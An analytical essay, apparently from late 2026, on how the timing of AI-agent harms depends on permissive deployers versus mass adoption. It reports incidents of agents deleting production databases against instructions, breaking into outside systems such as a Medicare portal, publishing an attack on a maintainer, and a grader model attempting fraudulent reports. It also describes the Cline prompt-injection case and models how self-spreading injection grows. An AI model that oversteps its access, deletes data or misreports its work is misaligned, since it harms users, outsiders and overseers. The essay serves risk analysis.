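When one firm hands its bookkeeping to an agent, its bookkeepers can look for work elsewhere. Bookkeepers in general will struggle to find work only if most employers do the same. A founder who gives an agent every password adds little to that risk, and no more than a careful firm that automates the same amount of work. Close supervision may even slow job losses, because it requires people.

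Dependence on agents also requires wide use, and it takes time to develop. If a hospital's scheduling agent fails in its first month, the staff who used to do the scheduling can take over again. After five years, few of them may remember how. Patients can still go to another hospital, unless the staff there have forgotten too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, one respondent feared that society would come to rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could simply switch them off to find a fault.

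Many agents can also fail in the same way because they share a model, which can do far more damage than the same number of separate failures. Suppose ten companies each process a tenth of a country's card payments, and each can handle 30% more than its usual load. If one or two stop working, the rest can take over their customers. If three stop at once, the other seven would each have to handle 43% more than usual, which is beyond their capacity.

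Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance of stopping in any month. If they fail independently, the chance that three or more stop in the same month is about 1 in 9,000. If all ten use the same model and stop only when it fails, that chance is 1 in 100. The average number of stoppages is the same in both cases.

A shared failure could start with a faulty update, or with something unfamiliar that reaches every firm at once, such as a new tax form. Stein warns that one bad update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure if the affected agents have tools to act there. Stein also notes that some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few models. Even if the model's developer causes the failure, typical firms determine how much damage it does, because they process most payments and run most power grids.

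Human reviewers make firms less likely to fail at the same time, since ten reviewers at ten companies are unlikely to miss the same error on the same day. Firms lose some of this protection when they replace reviewers with automated checks. If the checks run on the same model as the agents, they may miss the same error at every firm.

Agents in financial markets could also trigger reactions in one another, and Stein mentions the possibility of "agent bank runs". A bank with $1 billion in deposits and $100 million in cash can pay out only a tenth of its deposits at once. Human customers who hear a worrying rumour usually take hours or days to withdraw their money, which gives the bank time to borrow or sell assets. Agents with authority to move money could all react within a minute, and agents with similar training are more likely to react alike. If they manage more than a tenth of the deposits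 and withdraw all of that money at once, the bank runs out of cash.

This risk depends on how much money agents control, which may have little to do with how many firms use them. A hobbyist's agent with $5,000 in a bank makes no difference, but an investment fund with $150 million in the same bank could cause a crisis alone.

### Risks that need only one deployer

Destroying a system that other people rely on takes little skill, because an agent with the right access can do it with one command. Stein cites mistakes by agents in use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes them to tools that allowed irreversible actions. The number of people harmed depends on how many use the system, whether or not they use agents themselves. If a supplier's agent deletes the appointment records of 300 clinics, it disrupts appointments at all of them,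 including any that have banned AI.

Attacking outsiders is harder because the agent needs internet access, the ability to break into somebody else's system, and a task that a break-in would help it complete. For example, a deployer who asks an agent to list a competitor's prices may not think to forbid it from guessing the competitor's passwords.

It is harder still for an agent to keep running beyond its owner's control. It would have to copy its program to another machine, pay for or steal computing power there, and keep its access to a model. If it uses a company's hosted model, the company can stop it by closing the account. An agent that can copy and run an open-weight model doesn't need such an account, but the owner of the new machine can still turn it off.

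Reid and colleagues include populations of agents that replicate or take over shared infrastructure among the failures they examine. One deployer is enough to start such a population, which could then grow without a second deployer. The eventual harm depends on whether the agent makes copies faster than people remove them.

### Risks that depend on the strongest model

Some harms cannot happen until a more capable model exists, however careless deployers are. The laboratory that trains that model usually runs it first, so the laboratory has the first opportunity to cause an accident with it.

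The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation fit this description. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the incident as a model "breaking containment". Neither a hobbyist nor a typical firm was running the agents. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known control methods would have prevented the incident, the model's strength wasn't the only cause.

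The most permissive deployers gain access when the laboratory releases the model or when an open-weight model matches it. Restricting the release can delay access only until another developer offers something similar. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise says that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities and others don't, the whole world may still be at risk.

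### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

A self-spreading attack needs one starting point and enough other agents that are vulnerable to it. It could begin with prompt injection, which requires no direct contact with the agent, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If instructions hidden in a web page tell the agent to send the same text to other agents, the attack can spread by itself.

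Suppose each hijacked agent contacts k others, and a share p of them can be hijacked and will pass the attack on. Each hijacked agent then produces kp new ones on average, so an attack that starts with one agent hijacks about (kp)ⁿ in round n. If kp is below 1, the rounds shrink and the attack dies out. If kp is above 1, the attack can keep growing until it runs short of new agents. At k = 20, the threshold is p = 5%.

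A small change in p near the threshold greatly changes how far an attack spreads. With p at 4%, kp is 0.8, and an attack that starts with one agent reaches an average of five, including the first. With p at 6%, kp is 1.2, and the average rises to about 32 agents after ten rounds and about 55,000 after fifty, if there are that many left to hijack.

Even above the threshold, an attack can die out by chance in its first few rounds. With k at 20 and p at 6%, about two-thirds of attacks that start from a single agent die out. With ten separate starting points, the chance that at least one attack spreads widely is about 98%. A handful of careless deployers is therefore enough to start a large outbreak above the threshold, while even a hundred of them would produce only a hundred small outbreaks below it.

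Greater total adoption raises k. If an agent can write to 500 people and 4% of them have agents that read their messages, k is 20. If adoption doubles to 8%, k rises to 40 and the threshold for p falls from 5% to 2.5%. An attack that would previously have died out could then spread, even if nobody had become more careless.

Carelessness affects p. Kim and colleagues describe seven features of an agent's design, such as which outside data it reads and which tools it can use, and find that greater flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages is easier for an attacker to reach than one that reads only company files. An agent with long-term memory may store planted instructions and follow them in a later session. To pass the attack on, the agent must also be able to send messages without approval, or have an owner who approves whatever it asks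 to send.

A small minority of permissive deployers could sustain such an attack if their agents deal with one another often enough. Suppose the minority runs 1% of agents and only those agents can be hijacked. If agents contact others at random, kp at k = 20 is 0.2, which is too low to sustain the attack. But enthusiasts often join the same forums and install the same add-ons, so their agents may often deal with one another. If a quarter of each permissive agent's 20 contacts are also permissive, kp is 5. The attack would then spread quickly through the minority and mostly stop there, though it could still damage any employer's system that those agents could reach.

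The date of the first large outbreak therefore depends on both groups and on model developers. When many agents share a model, a trick that works on one will probably work on many, which raises p. One developer could also stop an outbreak by training the shared model to ignore the trick. Near the threshold, lowering p from 6% to 4% would be enough.

### When hijacking agents pays

Criminals have more reason to attack agents when more of them are worth hijacking. If an attack costs $100,000 to develop and brings in an average of $50 from each hijacked agent, it breaks even at 2,000 agents. Tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw were exposed to the internet in early 2026. If the number were 40,000, the attacker would break even by hijacking 5% of them.

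A criminal could justify spending the whole $100,000 to attack a single agent that controls $1 million in cryptocurrency, without needing thousands of victims. According to Stein, criminals have already manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Hijacking could become profitable if many hobbyists expose agents with access to a little money each, or if a few deployers expose agents with access to a lot. Typical firms add to the potential profit only if their agents are both worth hijacking and possible to hijack, so a firm that requires approval for every payment adds very little. Attacks may also become profitable without any new victims if better AI makes them cheaper to develop.

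### The risks compared

In the table, "minority" means tail deployers and "majority" means typical firms.

| Risk | What it needs | Who sets its date | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Agents doing a large share of the work in many firms | Majority | Mostly theoretical in early 2026, according to Stein |
| Dependence on agents | Wide use for long enough that people lose the old skills | Majority | An expert's warning in the survey by Saeri and colleagues |
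| Many firms failing alike | A shared model in firms that would otherwise cover for one another | Majority, with the model's developer as a possible trigger | A risk that Stein describes without a recorded case |
| Unstable markets | Agents in control of a large share of the money | Majority, or one very large deployer | Mostly theoretical in early 2026, according to Stein |
| Destruction of a shared system | One agent with access | Minority | Deleted databases and exposed patient records |
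| Attack on outsiders | One capable agent with internet access | Minority or a laboratory | The Hugging Face incident |
| Agent beyond its owner's control | One agent that can copy itself and find computing power | Minority or a laboratory, once models are capable enough | Partial: OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment |
| Harm that no earlier model could do | The strongest model | The laboratory that trains it, then whoever gets access | The Hugging Face incident |
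| Self-spreading attack | One starting point and kp above 1 | Both groups | Hijacking of individual agents, described by Kim and colleagues |
| Hijacking for profit | Enough money within reach of agents that criminals can hijack | Mostly the minority | Thefts of cryptocurrency |

The evidence is strongest for harms that need only one deployer, as we would expect while adoption is low. This pattern is little guide to how bad the harms that grow with adoption will be. A failure that requires half of all firms to use agents can't happen while few do, so the absence of such failures is weak evidence that they are unlikely later.

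### How other researchers sort the risks

Stein sorts agent risks by cause. Someone may exploit an agent for harmful purposes (misuse), an agent may do something its user didn't intend (mistakes and misalignment), or agents may replace human operators on a large scale (structural risks).

Structural risks all require widespread use of agents, but Stein's category of mistakes and misalignment includes both a single agent that deletes a database and a faulty update that disables agents around the world. The category helps somebody who wants to fix the model, because both failures may have the same technical cause. It is less useful for predicting when failures will happen, since the deletion could happen at the first startup to use an agent and the worldwide failure could take years to become possible. Gardhouse and colleagues divide the risks by what the law has to address: performance, misuse,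 privacy, equity and oversight. Most of these problems can arise at a single firm, but unequal access to the economic benefits of agents is a problem only when the benefits are large.

Stein's download data hint at where the risks that grow with total adoption might appear first. About half of tool use was in the United States, a fifth in Western Europe and only 5% in China, though the location data come from a registry that mainly serves Western users. Since software work made up 90% of downloads, a shared failure in 2026 would probably have disrupted programmers well before banks.

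Saeri and colleagues asked their experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would cause between 2025 and 2030. Over three rounds, from September to November 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

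If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave the highest chances of catastrophe to dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and to weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with safeguards |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
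| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

A few people with a strong model can do enormous harm through dangerous capabilities or weapons. Environmental harm, unemployment and much of the concentration of power require wide use. The experts gave all five risks almost the same chance, so their answers don't support the idea that catastrophe can come only from a reckless few or only from mass adoption.

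The category closest to this subject is "multi-agent risks", which covers conflict and collusion between agents, failures that cascade between agents, and new security weaknesses. Of the 272 experts, 109 said they had expertise in it. It was not among the five most severe risks, and its estimated chance of catastrophe with safeguards was between 5% and 10%.

That middling result may understate the danger. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks", and other experts may have counted damage from a cyberattack spread by agents under cyberattacks. Another worried more about many systems working together faster than humans can follow than about the sudden rise of a single powerful system. The category also mixes harms that require different numbers of agents, since two can collude on a price but it takes a great many to bring down a banking system.

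The percentages deserve some caution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Axios reported the result for dangerous capabilities as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions, but the experts' definition of catastrophe also included purely financial losses. However, the survey ended months before the Hugging Face incident, which might have raised some estimates.

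Saeri and colleagues also argue that for some of the most severe risks, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale, so prevention has to start with the developers of general-purpose models. This is convincing for a model that can design weapons, but less so for the deletion of a database, which the deployer could have prevented by withholding one password.

### Whether cheaper and better agents change the sorting

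This classification could soon be out of date, because a risk that requires thousands of deployers today may require only one when agents are cheaper. Stein worries, for instance, that agents could flood government websites or emergency phone lines designed for human use. If having an agent fill in a form costs $1, a million forms cost $1 million, and a flood would probably require many separate users. At a tenth of a cent each, a million forms cost $1,000, and one consultant could cause the flood by accident by telling an agent to apply for every grant that any client might qualify for.

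The critic is right about floods and some other risks. Cheap messages raise k, the number of agents that each hijacked agent contacts. If k is 2,000, a self-spreading attack needs only one in 2,000 agents to be susceptible, so a very small careless minority could keep it going. Better models also become available to more people over time, so a danger that begins at one laboratory can later arise at any careless startup.

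Agents also help build the tools that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new packages of agent tools in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Many programmers may have checked that work carefully. But a deployer who lets an agent write and publish tools without review could release hundreds of faulty ones, and other deployers would spread the faults by installing those tools.

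Risks can also move in the other direction, so that it again takes many deployers to cause the harm. For example, a government website can limit how many forms it accepts from one applicant, and a bank can delay large withdrawals by software. The table therefore describes 2026, and anyone using it in 2028 should first check what one deployer can do by then.

Mass unemployment and dependence are less likely to become risks that one careless deployer could cause. A small company can't make other firms dismiss their bookkeepers, however cheap its agents are. It could put those firms out of business by doing the bookkeeping for all their customers, but then the customers would have adopted the agents indirectly. The harm would still require agents to do a great deal of work, even if only one company ran them.

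Even the risks that need volume can therefore grow when the Census Bureau's count of firms does not. For example, agents at the same firms could go from handling 1% of an industry's payments to handling half.

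## Whether the most permissive deployers can reach anything dangerous

One careless deployer is enough to wipe out a shared system, but only if that deployer's agent can access it. An agent with full control of a hobbyist's old laptop may have no such access.

### The case for reassurance

Hospitals, banks and grid operators control many of the systems that could do the most damage, and they are cautious largely for that reason. Regulators inspect banks because they hold other people's deposits, but have no reason to inspect a hobbyist's photo collection, whose loss would harm only its owner. If dangerous access makes organisations careful, the most permissive deployers will rarely have such access.

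Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that large companies would adopt OpenClaw much more slowly than individuals. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought it was good that hobbyists were going first.

Good defences also seem to stop AI-assisted break-ins. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attacker with little technical skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. According to Amazon's investigation, the attacker gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones. The same defences should stop a hobbyist's agent that isn't trying to break in.

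The argument makes a large difference to when we should expect the first incident. In the earlier model, 1,000 of 100,000 deployers are permissive, and each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident in any month. Suppose that 10% of all deployers control something dangerous. If permissiveness and access were unrelated, 100 permissive deployers would have dangerous access, and we would expect their first incident after about ten months. If only 1% of permissive deployers have such access, that is 10 deployers, and the expected wait is more than eight years.

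But permissive users tend to give their agents access to everything they have. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that agents become more interesting and more dangerous as they get more access, and Krebs on Security describes OpenClaw as most useful when it can reach its owner's entire digital life. The reassuring argument therefore depends on permissive users having little access to give, and some have more than they realise.

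### Small suppliers with many clients

A company with five employees may hold the data of hundreds of clinics and have no security staff.

A supplier's mistake can spread to its users' computers, as happened with Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to the security firm grith.ai, whose account Krebs on Security summarises, Cline used an agent to sort bug reports filed on GitHub. Anyone could start the agent by filing a report, and Cline did not properly check the titles for hostile instructions. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

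Carelessness was only part of the cause in this case, since it also took an attacker and several other flaws for a badly protected agent to lead to a harmful update. Still, the attacker eventually reached much more through the agent than the agent could reach directly.

The evidence shows that a supplier can spread an agent's failure to its customers, but not how often permissive suppliers have that much reach. Snyk, which sells AI security products, collected testimonials from people who run entire companies through OpenClaw, but the testimonials don't show whether those companies hold anyone else's data. Cruz's scan found exposed copies in healthcare and finance, but didn't show what those copies could reach.

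### Credentials that an agent finds

An agent can have access to things its owner has forgotten. Suppose a freelance web designer asks an agent to tidy up an old laptop. One of the files contains a password for a former client's online shop, and the client never changed it. The agent can now reach the shop's customer records, although the designer thinks it only has access to the laptop.

Owners can prevent this by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one, that has no old passwords on it. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many OpenClaw users install it on personal devices without isolating it.

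Strangers can also collect the credentials that an owner has deliberately given an agent. O'Reilly, who counted exposed OpenClaw control pages in January, warned that a misconfigured page lets outsiders read every password and digital key the agent uses. They could then impersonate the owner, download months of private messages and change what the owner sees. For a hobbyist, the harm is mostly personal, but a consultant's keys may give outsiders access to several clients' systems.

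This evidence is stronger on strangers stealing credentials than on agents finding and misusing them unprompted. O'Reilly described what an intruder could take but did not count thefts. Many of the keys probably give access to nothing more valuable than a paid account with an AI company. The first serious harm depends on the few that give access to something more valuable, and an owner who has forgotten about such a key can't warn anyone about it.

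### Other people's systems on the internet

An agent with open internet access can try to enter any system connected to the internet. Whether it succeeds depends on its skill and the target's defences, and the deployer may not have considered either.

The attacker in Amazon's investigation looked for exposed management ports and for weak passwords not backed by a second check, such as a code sent to a phone. Organisations that are slow to adopt agents, including the hospitals and power grids that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, can have the same weaknesses. Banning agents doesn't strengthen a hospital's weak passwords, so the caution that keeps the hospital from causing an accident may not protect it from an accident that someone else causes.

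A permissive deployer can cause harm this way by accident only if its agent attempts a break-in that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic's models have pursued their goals by manipulating people on the internet.

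These cases show that capable agents sometimes cross into other people's systems, but not how often an agent would do so while ordering groceries or filing invoices for a hobbyist. Of the ways a permissive deployer can reach something dangerous, this one depends most on how capable the model is.

### Employees at cautious firms

An accountant who connects a personal agent to a bank's email gives it access to the bank's information with only the supervision a hobbyist would provide. OpenClaw can also connect to Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, so one employee's agent may be able to read messages from colleagues who have never used an agent.

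This can be dangerous even if the employee grants only ordinary permissions. Krebs on Security describes Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, content from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. A work inbox provides all three, since it holds confidential messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply.

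The hard part of a break-in is usually getting from the first computer to the valuable ones. Orca Security, which sells cloud security, warns that an intruder already inside a firm's network who can plant instructions for a trusted agent may be able to use the agent's access instead of breaking into each server.

Estimates of how common such agents are come mostly from companies and industry bodies with an interest in security. In a survey by Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, 77% of 1,200 security professionals were at least somewhat comfortable with letting autonomous AI act without human oversight. Ivanti's chief security officer thought they shouldn't be comfortable with this. Their answers don't show that any of them allowed it, but firms would rely on these people to enforce a ban.

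The Cloud Security Alliance's survey on hard-to-monitor access routes is more relevant, but it doesn't count unapproved agents. The Census Bureau has no commercial interest in the answer, but its evidence of unofficial AI use covers chatbots as well as agents. The number of employees who have connected a permissive agent to a sensitive system therefore remains unknown.

### How far behind the hobbyists' models are

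Hobbyists who run open-weight models are now months behind users of the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. He did the same for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

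Other comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the gap on its own index over 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What was compared | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
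| Best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The shortest delay in the table depends partly on the day Raschka chose. The delay was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The longer delay on private tests may mean that developers of open-weight models have prepared for the public ones, in which case the shorter figures understate how far those models lag.

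Even ten months is short compared with the time typical firms may take to adopt agents. In the earlier adoption model, the median firm adopted them about nine years after the first 1%. Over that period, hobbyists would get many generations of stronger open-weight models.

The most permissive deployers already have access to considerable cyberattack skills through open-weight models. A published security fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who studies it before users have updated. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Barry's measure of cybersecurity skills. Because the researchers wanted those attacks, this is evidence of what an open-weight agent could do if it went wrong, but not of how likely that is.

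The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many hobbyists can't run them at home. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top on a general index of ability, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

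But hobbyists can also use closed models. An OpenClaw owner can connect it to the best public closed model on the day it comes out, unless the provider closes the account. The open-weight delay is therefore how long hobbyists must wait to use a given ability without a provider who could cut them off.

Using a weaker model also reduces the risk only of harms that require skill. A weak model can still delete a database, and it may be more likely than a stronger one to do so by misunderstanding its task.

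Open-weight models are also no longer mainly for hobbyists. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs found that both startups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

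The chairs consider this a security risk and were arguing for keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Mozilla's data are still consistent with their account. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical firms, and a survey of developers that Mozilla commissioned or co-produced found that open models reached production less often than closed ones.

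The House report weakens the assumption that people who run open-weight models have nothing valuable within reach. But using one doesn't make a company careless, and Airbnb may supervise a Chinese model as closely as any other.

### Developers with strong models and wide access

AI developers are the clearest exception to the idea that permissive deployers rarely have access to anything dangerous. They have the strongest models before anyone else, and their agents may have access to valuable code, computing power and the models themselves.

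Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. The company monitors internal use and runs some agents in sandboxes, which limit what the agents can reach. Yet Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the report's topics. A company that is generally cautious can thus still act like one of the most permissive deployers with one group of agents.

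Rules about releasing models may not cover how a company uses them internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that one of the company's safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when models change every few months, but it also lets the company decide how much freedom its own agents get.

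According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

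Why a risk is low matters more for timing than the rating itself, because safeguards can keep a risk low as models improve if they keep working, while the protection from limited ability disappears. In November, a second review with much wider access to Anthropic's data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still considered the catastrophic risk low.

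For the first review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers were judging catastrophic risk, so a smaller but still serious accident could be more likely than their conclusion suggests.

Employees at the developers seem less comfortable. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, but they know things that outsiders don't.

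Some staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from hobbyists and so strengthen the argument that hobbyists can't reach anything dangerous. But it would also leave the strongest agents with deployers that have some of the widest access. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### How much overlap is enough

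In late 2026, the organisations that are more permissive with AI agents are probably still, fairly consistently, the ones with less access to anything dangerous. The typical OpenClaw owner can't open a hospital's patient files, and hospitals have good reasons not to give an unsupervised agent that access. This pattern is much weaker among small suppliers and individual employees, and at AI developers it sometimes doesn't hold at all.

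A few exceptions can cancel most of its effect on timing. In the model above, 10,000 deployers have dangerous access and only 10 of them are permissive, so the expected wait is more than eight years. Suppose that 1% of the other 9,990 have an employee who has secretly connected a permissive agent to the dangerous system. That adds about 100 agents and cuts the expected wait to nine months, slightly less than the ten months expected if permissiveness and access were unrelated. A survey of firms would still find that nearly all permissive deployers had little access.

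The 1% is invented and may be too high. Most employees can reach only part of their employer's systems, and access to an accountant's inbox is less dangerous than access to the payment system. But even at 0.1%, the expected wait would be about four years, half as long as without the employees.

Better models are likely to weaken the inverse relation most, because they can use ordinary internet access to get into other people's systems. Hobbyists receive stronger models each year even if the open-weight delay stays constant. Raschka's figures show no steady fall in that delay, which was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

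Wider adoption also brings agents closer to valuable systems. O'Reilly expects AI assistants to become common in companies whether or not the companies are ready. As approved agents become common, unapproved ones may be harder to notice, and small suppliers may feel more pressure to give their agents the same access as competitors' agents.

Restricted releases do limit which models permissive deployers can reach, but perhaps not for long. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If Axios is right about the models that developers were holding back in November, the gap may since have widened. Hobbyists would then wait longer for models that developers could already use in their own agents.

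## Who deployed the agents in recorded incidents

If the most permissive deployers determine when harm begins, the first recorded accidents should mostly involve their agents. By December 2026, enough accidents had been recorded to check this roughly. In the best-documented ones, the deployer was usually an individual, a small software company or an AI laboratory. Ordinary firms rarely appear, which could mean that they have few accidents or that they don't disclose them.

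### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used PocketOS's own token, a kind of digital key, to access the systems of Railway, the company's host. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses at Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token was on the customer's machine. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent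 That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, described a key to Amazon's cloud instead, based on an interview with the head of a security vendor, but both companies' accounts contradict this.

The two companies disagree about why a token for web addresses could delete a database. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, Crane had given the agent more access than he realized.

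Crane had also tried to restrain the agent. It was supposed to work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, and its written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. But no person had to approve the deletion, and Railway's interface carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane had paid for the most expensive model and believed he was following the vendors' advice. He was less reckless than a founder who knowingly gives an agent the production password.

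Crane's customers suffered much of the damage. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Railway recovered the missing data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive reaching Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

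### Other individuals and small companies

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service in which an AI agent builds software, when the agent deleted live data during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Losing a record about an executive doesn't necessarily hurt the executive, so most of the damage was probably to Lemkin's own project. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reported a similar accident involving an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website.

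Crane and Lemkin both restricted their agents with instructions but left them technically able to do the damage. They were more permissive than they intended, like the Meta director whose agent emptied her inbox.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer who helps maintain a free software project, after he rejected code it had submitted. An individual had deployed the agent and given it the means to publish online, and apparently nobody reviewed the post first. This is the clearest case of an unusually permissive deployer's agent harming an outsider, though the harm to the volunteer's reputation was small compared with a leak of medical records.

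One widely reported case probably didn't involve an agent. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, relayed a Swedish newspaper's claim that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its servers, and that the agent had deleted an entire edited season of *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The loss was real, and TV4 had to postpone the series until 2027. TV4 had little to gain by blaming a person instead of a machine, so its explanation is more credible unless new evidence appears.

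### Laboratories, a government institute and Amazon

OpenAI has far more money and security expertise than PocketOS, but its agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file.

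OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records or personal information. The Australian government bore the cost, mostly of investigating the breach and securing the portal. OpenAI's supervision was slow. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but the company didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency took another day and a half to notice it. Australia's prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

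By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. The owners of the website and the wallet had no part in the tests. Other cases stayed within OpenAI, such as one in which a model that graded other models tried to submit fraudulent reports.

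*OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that the first six cases on OpenAI's list all came from training or evaluation. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. These agents had no customers, so a count of firms that have adopted agents would not include them.

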